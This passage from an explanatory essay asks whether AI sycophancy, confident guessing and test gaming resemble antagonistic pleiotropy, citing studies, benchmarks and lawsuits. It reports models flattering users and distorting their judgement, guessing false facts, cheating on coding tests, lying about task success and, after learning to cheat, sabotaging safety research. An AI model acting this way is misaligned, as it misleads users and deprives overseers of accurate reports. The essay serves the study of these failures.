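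| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect persisted even when the reply had a machine-like tone or was labelled as coming from an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those in the flattering condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters in the critical condition.

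Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is better evidence for the first test than the HH episode, because the experimenters controlled the flattery.

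The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took a neutral reply as approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means that part of the gap could come from people disliking a model that told them they were wrong.

Flattery distorted people's judgement in the same conversation that earned the model its good rating, so this harm wasn't delayed. Selection didn't penalise it because the person giving the rating didn't notice it. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to antagonistic pleiotropy. The experiment didn't measure later consequences, such as a friendship that nobody repaired.

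### Following users for longer

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included the missing neutral condition and followed people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

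People in the flattering group felt better understood than those in the neutral group from the start, and the gap widened over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. This suggests that users did not gradually learn to discount the flattery. The flattering group also found the conversations more helpful, and by the end they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one.

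The users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers also found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. The drop in satisfaction appears to come from comparing the chatbot with people, because it was associated with how close the chatbot came to making users feel as well understood as the people in their lives did.

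These results count against flattery fitting the pattern on the fourth test, which is whether the cost reduces the bearer's own later success. A model that makes human company slightly less satisfying faces less competition from it. But three weeks may be too short for users to turn against the model. Participants also earned a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, so the study cannot show whether they would have chosen to stop using it.

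Longer studies don't isolate the effect of flattery. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether by then. But the study didn't compare a flattering chatbot with a plainer one, and people who had quit may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

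Some users already distrust flattery. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 12 participants worried that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. One of them also described the instant, judgement-free feedback as "sort of addicting". This suspicion might make people trust a model less without making them use it less, and a company that measures success by daily users would count only a drop in use as a loss.

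### One change in training, two effects

The third test requires a single cause for both the reward and the harm. The closest AI counterpart to altering one gene is an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the result.

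The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, with error rates an average of 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, so the warm models were also more inclined to agree with falsehoods.

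To check whether warmth was responsible, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate. On two standard benchmarks of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models performed about as well as before, except that the smallest lost some knowledge. In most cases, a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have seen a friendlier model with no loss of ability.

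This is good evidence that one change can produce both warmth and false agreement, but it meets only part of the third test. The team did not measure whether users would choose the warm models, so evidence of the early reward has to come from other studies. Their warm style also included validating language, which may have taught the models to agree as well as to be kind. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) studied a related problem, that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful output. Training on conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies made the models less vulnerable. At least some of the damage from warmth training therefore depends on how developers build the data.

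El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured both the reward and the harm, though the harm was deception rather than flattery. They trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote rival versions of each item, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the model was trained on the winner. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained models produced harmful content more often than the untrained ones.

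In the social media results, disinformation did not always rise with popularity. Simulated readers chose one trained version of the Qwen model over the untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The Llama model trained in the same way also became more popular, with 52.4 per cent of readers' choices, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

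El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The share of that model's pitches containing misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. An extra false claim in about one pitch in 300 cannot explain that lead, so most of the appeal must have come from something else in the writing. Training for approval increased both the appeal and the false claims, but the false claims look more like a correlated response than the source of the reward.

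If the link between approval and flattery were rigid, developers could not reduce flattery without losing approval. Anthropic has had some success in reducing flattery. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their lives. It found flattery in 9 per cent of them overall, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they did not.

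Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. It ran a stress test that started from real conversations in which earlier Claude models had flattered the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered the user half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new data. Similarly, Williams expected selection to favour other genes that reduce the late harm of a useful one. The parallel would be closer if Anthropic had also shown whether users liked the newer model less, because a trade-off implies that reducing the later harm should also remove some of the early reward.

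### Harm to users, cost to developers

Some users have suffered far more than a slight fall in social satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, was one of the three. He began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and took his life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. These cases don't show how often flattery causes a crisis that would not have happened otherwise.

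OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who were already ill. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may not be the cause, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the result should still worry any developer that selects models by how often users return.

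OpenAI has begun to face lawsuits over these harms. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful death suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states chiefly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The complaints also cover children's data, dangerous medical advice and autonomous agents, so only part of the legal cost would be due to flattery.

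Four private suits followed in San Francisco on the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation behind them, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, another suit alleges that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A California court is handling many of the earlier private cases together. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the San Francisco proceedings have yet to settle whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

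The second test, that harm appears after the selection decisions, is therefore easy to pass. The fourth is harder, and the answer depends on whether the harm falls on a version, a model or a model line. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days, so flattery did harm that version, but almost immediately. GPT-4o as a whole largely escaped the legal cost. OpenAI replaced it as the default with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, the same month in which Raine's parents sued. The states' suits came almost 18 months after the April update. At the illustrative rates used earlier, harm at month 18 has a weight of 0.15 for a single model and 0.83 for a model line.

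Flattery has harmed OpenAI itself, but nobody has shown that the harm outweighs the reward. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update to 800 million by November 2025. The bad publicity may have slowed that growth, and the flattery may have helped it. When GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, but OpenAI behaved as though reducing flattery had taken away some of the early reward.

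A large judgment against OpenAI, or a lasting fall in use that researchers could trace to flattery, would change the result for the developer. So far, much of the harm has fallen on users and their families. This fits the rival explanation, in which third parties bear the harm and selection against flattery is therefore weak.

The delay before harm appeared only partly explains why OpenAI failed to catch it. OpenAI could have tested for exaggerated agreement before the April release, since it shows up in a single conversation and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Dependence and delusion, however, can develop over weeks of use, so a brief trial would miss them. OpenAI still had an early warning of these in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. But the company was not yet searching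 conversations for signs of psychological distress.

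## Does confident guessing fit the pattern?

A model guesses confidently when it gives a definite answer instead of admitting that it does not know. Wrong guesses are a common form of hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. The reward for guessing is easier to measure than the reward for flattery because much of it comes from benchmark scoring rules.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives the standard explanation for confident guessing. It argues that the first stage of training produces errors for statistical reasons, and that the tests developers use afterwards give them little reason to remove the guesses.

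### How pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues showed that this leads to false statements even if everything in the text is true. They compared writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model will misclassify some of them, and its errors in writing are tied to that failure:

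rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misclassification

The full version subtracts two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Pretraining keeps this correction small because a mismatch would make the model's predictions worse.

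Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. To estimate how many such facts a model is missing, Kalai and colleagues used a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the text. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

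This result covers pretrained models, which have to match the text they learned from. It doesn't mean that a finished chatbot must guess. OpenAI argues in its blog post *Why language models hallucinate* that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### How grading preserves guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real users out of ten. Even there, an honest "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

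Suppose two models can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 60 and scores 40. The other guesses, gets a fifth of its guesses right, and scores 52 with 48 errors. The second model would rank higher on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that the grader should deduct t/(1 − t) points for every error. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

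p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 75 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.75 points on average and loses 0.25 × 3, which is also 0.75, so it breaks even with a blank. Anything less certain loses points. The guessing model's 60 guesses, each with a 20 per cent chance, lose an average of 2.2 points apiece, or 132 in total, and bring its score down from 40 to −92.

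| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40 | −92 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | −380 |

The two models behave identically in every row. Only the scoring rule changes, and it reverses their order.

### What a model loses when it stops guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested real models in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

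| Model | Scoring rule stated? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes, errors are free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes, errors are free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the instructions don't mention scoring, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy but makes more than three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the most informative comparison is between GPT-5-mini's two results, where the model's knowledge is the same. When the instructions encouraged it to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its errors by 55.9 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, but those were enough to put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy.

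The team also tried a simple way to reduce guessing in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained. The table shows average scores per question, with no scoring rule stated.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Score with 1-point penalty, before | Score with 1-point penalty, after |
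|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The repair lowered accuracy in all four models, by 3 to 13 points, so the guessing had been rewarded early on and was not just an accidental fault. A developer who judged the repair by accuracy alone would have discarded it, although it improved every model's score when errors were penalized.

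Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, and the repaired models did better at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because it came from a different repair. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the team had the models choose the better of their two answers instead. Stating the rule wasn't enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four unrepaired models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

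### A benchmark that penalises errors

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or partly right answer scores 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100 and is above zero only if the model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

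Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

A rate of 80 per cent therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one four times out of five, not that 80 per cent of its answers were false.

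At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high reasoning) had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but GPT-5 guessed so often that its net score was about −10. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though none of the models they tested attempted fewer than 42 per cent of the questions. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis blamed earlier benchmarks for encouraging models and the laboratories that train them to attempt every question.

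Scores have since risen sharply. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that most models could answer, along with 600 it had already published, and added new ones. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. The table gives results from both versions, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the row.

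| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

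A model's net score can rise without the model becoming more cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 leads mainly because it answers more questions correctly. It still gets about 12 per cent of all the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it doesn't get right.

### Do models abstain more now?

A specialised benchmark may have little influence if developers care more about general rankings. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25 per cent of the score. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent.

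Under the version 5.0.1 weights, the imaginary model that abstains gets 4 points for its 40 per cent accuracy and the full 5 for never hallucinating, a total of 9. The one that guesses gets 5.2 for accuracy and nothing for avoiding hallucination, because all its other answers are wrong. The abstaining model therefore leads by 3.8 index points, compared with 5.5 under the version 4 weights. Another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10 per cent and gives no credit for abstaining. If the models performed the same way on it, the lead would shrink by 1.2 points.

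At least one major index therefore now favours abstaining on factual questions, but models haven't consistently become more cautious. Google's have changed most, from a hallucination rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 4 per cent for the best versions of Gemini 4. The new questions could explain some of that drop, but probably not most of it. OpenAI's rate fell from 81 per cent for GPT-5 to 51 per cent for GPT-5.1, then rose to 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, all on the original questions. The index already included the hallucination rate by then, but GPT-5.5 still ranked first overall in April 2026, as bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36 per cent at the time.

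Even the improvement at Google doesn't show that the scoring caused it, since Google may have been responding to customers or may have found a better training method. To isolate the effect of the scoring, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer chose between candidates by accuracy or by a penalised score.

### Guesses that look like knowledge

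A guess would do less harm if readers could recognize it from its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and a form missing a crucial detail. For instance, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to the incomplete question is to ask which chief.

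The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. On the questions they attempted, their error rate rose from 39.1 per cent with the complete form to 52.0 per cent with the incomplete one. Across both forms, 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 per cent) than when they were right (11.1 per cent), but the difference was too small to be much use as a warning, since 40.2 per cent of unhedged answers were still wrong.

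Sadi and colleagues counted both plain statements and answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely" as "no hedge", so the label doesn't mean an answer was emphatic. Only 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

Unhedged wording can make a wrong answer more attractive at first. In an experiment with a fictional AI search engine, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. As a result, people's own answers became more accurate. A developer who removed the hedges would therefore have a system that users trusted more and that misled them more often.

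### Who pays for the errors

The harm from an invented fact often appears well after the conversation. In March 2023 two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and in June the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, published a few months earlier, after a reader found references to works that did not exist. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model in preparing the report.

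In both cases the model's user paid, not its developer. Courts have also considered whether a developer should pay. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer falsely stating that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong. Such warnings leave people who rely on a guess to bear much of the loss if it is wrong.

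None of these cases measures how many customers a developer loses through guessing. People may lose trust gradually, and they may distrust chatbots in general instead of the one that misled them. If so, a developer that trained its models to abstain would lower only its own accuracy scores, but its competitors would share the gain in trust.

### Applying the five tests

If the bearer of the trait is a single model, guessing passes the third test more clearly than flattery does. That test requires the reward and the harm to have the same cause. One instruction gave GPT-5-mini a higher accuracy score and more than three times as many errors. An instruction isn't a learned disposition, but the repair of four other models also suggests a shared cause.

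The first test is whether the trait is selected because of its early reward. Guessing raises benchmark scores, but there is less evidence that it determines which models developers release or customers adopt. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, so accuracy can't have been the only consideration. GPT-5.5 reached the top of the index with a very high hallucination rate, but the index covers many other abilities, and guessing probably lowered GPT-5.5's score under the index's weights.

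Confident guessing meets the second test in cases like the lawyers' and Deloitte's, where the harm came long after the model's release. It has not yet met the fourth test, which requires the harm to reduce the model's own later success, because users suffered most of the documented losses.

The fifth test is whether selection is weak because the harm comes late, and the answer differs for benchmarks and users. A benchmark grader detects a wrong answer immediately but doesn't penalize it, so delay doesn't explain the guessing, and Goodhart's law fits better. A user who can't check an answer may discover the error only months later, after the developer has already counted that user as satisfied. Antagonistic pleiotropy reasonably describes what happens with users, though the size of the effect is unknown.

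The origin of the errors is closer to mutation accumulation, in which harmful traits arise without any early benefit. Nobody selects a model for believing a particular wrong birthday. Unlike random mutations, pretraining errors are predictable. Every developer's model will tend to be wrong about rare facts, so the fault being common to all chatbots isn't evidence that it was once useful.

Later selection can then preserve confident guessing because it scores points. This resembles antagonistic pleiotropy, except that the link between benefit and harm depends on a scoring rule, which benchmark designers can change by choosing a different penalty for errors. Biological trade-offs can also depend on circumstances, as with the *age-1* worms and their food supply, but the worms can't control those circumstances.

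A new penalty cannot remove the whole trade-off, because a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which of its answers are right. GPT-5-mini withheld some correct answers along with the wrong ones, and a user who wanted its best guess would have been worse off. The right penalty also depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry.

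## Does test gaming fit the pattern?

Test gaming means raising a score without doing what the test is meant to measure. A model can do it by satisfying an automatic grader without completing the task. A developer can do it by trying many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best result. The trait belongs to the model in the first case and to the developer in the second, so the five tests may give different results for each.

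### Many versions, one published score

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. People enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's skill from pairwise contests, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their direct comparisons.

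In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests. They found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site.

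Trying many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and some versions get lucky. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck alone would put the best of 27 identical copies about 20 points above its true level, on average.

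The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two variants of a bigger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts to train on. When the team raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

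In April 2025 Meta entered Llama-4 Maverick Experimental on the LMArena leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*). A few days later LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and announced changes to its rules.

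Meta's entry passes the third of the five tests, because submitting a separate version brought both the high rank and the criticism. It is less certain that the entry passes the first test, which requires the trait to win selection. Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on the Arena can tip a developer's choice between candidate versions. But Meta released a different version from the one that ranked second, so the ranking may have brought Llama 4 publicity without determining which version people received.

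The criticism came after the release, as the second test requires, but only days after. Nobody seems to have measured whether Meta lost users because of it or whether fewer developers built on Llama, so it is unclear whether the case passes the fourth test. Choosing whichever of several versions scored highest by luck may not do the model any hidden harm, because the chosen version is no worse than the others and only performs below its published score.

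The developer's case fails the fifth test, which requires selection to be weak because the harm comes late. LMArena responded to the Maverick discrepancy within days. Private testing attracted less criticism because few people knew about it, and immediate harm would have been just as easy to miss. Ferrara compares the Maverick episode with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Volkswagen kept its advantage until researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Concealment and Goodhart's law explain such cases better than antagonistic pleiotropy does.

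### How often models cheat

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check grades the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that passes the check without solving the problem earns the same reward as one that solves it, so training also reinforces this cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

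In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen coding problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak.

Measured rates vary widely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several from 2026:

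- The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of a programming benchmark.
- Cursor, which makes programming software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer.
- In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found severe misconduct, such as lying about whether a task had succeeded, in nearly 2 per cent.

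These rates come from different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so they don't show a trend. Results also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, but on another benchmark the more capable models cheated less.

METR (2026) showed how much cheating can affect a score when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

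| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which removes the reward for it. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported a time horizon more than twenty times as long, though METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

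### From cheating to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect a model in several ways. They gave a model information about possible cheats and trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, which were open to cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although the training had rewarded only success on the coding tasks. Rogero adds that later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

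The Anthropic team was able to weaken this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not follow. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. It may work because a model with permission to cheat is following instructions and doesn't learn to defy them, but Rogero notes that the reason is still poorly understood.

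Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, five times in each condition. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The team then measured misconduct with a combined score that included an automated audit and scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

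Models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained in a repaired environment, where cheating didn't work, scored lower, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the misconduct. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

This is the closest AI evidence for pleiotropy in the strict sense, because one change in training affected behaviour in apparently unrelated situations. It also shows that the effects can be separated. With inoculation prompting, the model is still rewarded for cheating but shows much less of the wider misconduct, similar to how Williams expected certain genes to keep calcium out of the arteries. Any harm from the cheating itself remains.

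Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples instead of rewards and found that explicitly requesting an unwanted behaviour during training made the models less likely to learn it. This worked in four settings without substantially reducing the abilities the team wanted the models to learn.

The separation is not always reliable. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than those of any cheating model not trained on the documents. They also note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) caution in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can hide wider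 misconduct until a particular context triggers it.

Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to other misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied coding environments. Unlike the Anthropic team, they did not tell the models about possible cheats. Both models learned to cheat often and also cheated in some unfamiliar environments, but they showed essentially no wider misconduct. Telling one of them during training that cheating was terrible and evil might have taught it to see itself as disobedient, but this made almost no difference.

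Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. Both models can develop wider misconduct after training on bad examples, so they are not immune to it. The reinforcement learning may have been too short or too concentrated on software tasks, and it worked less well on Kimi. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model that learns to cheat will become generally untrustworthy.

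### Copying from teammates

Models can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

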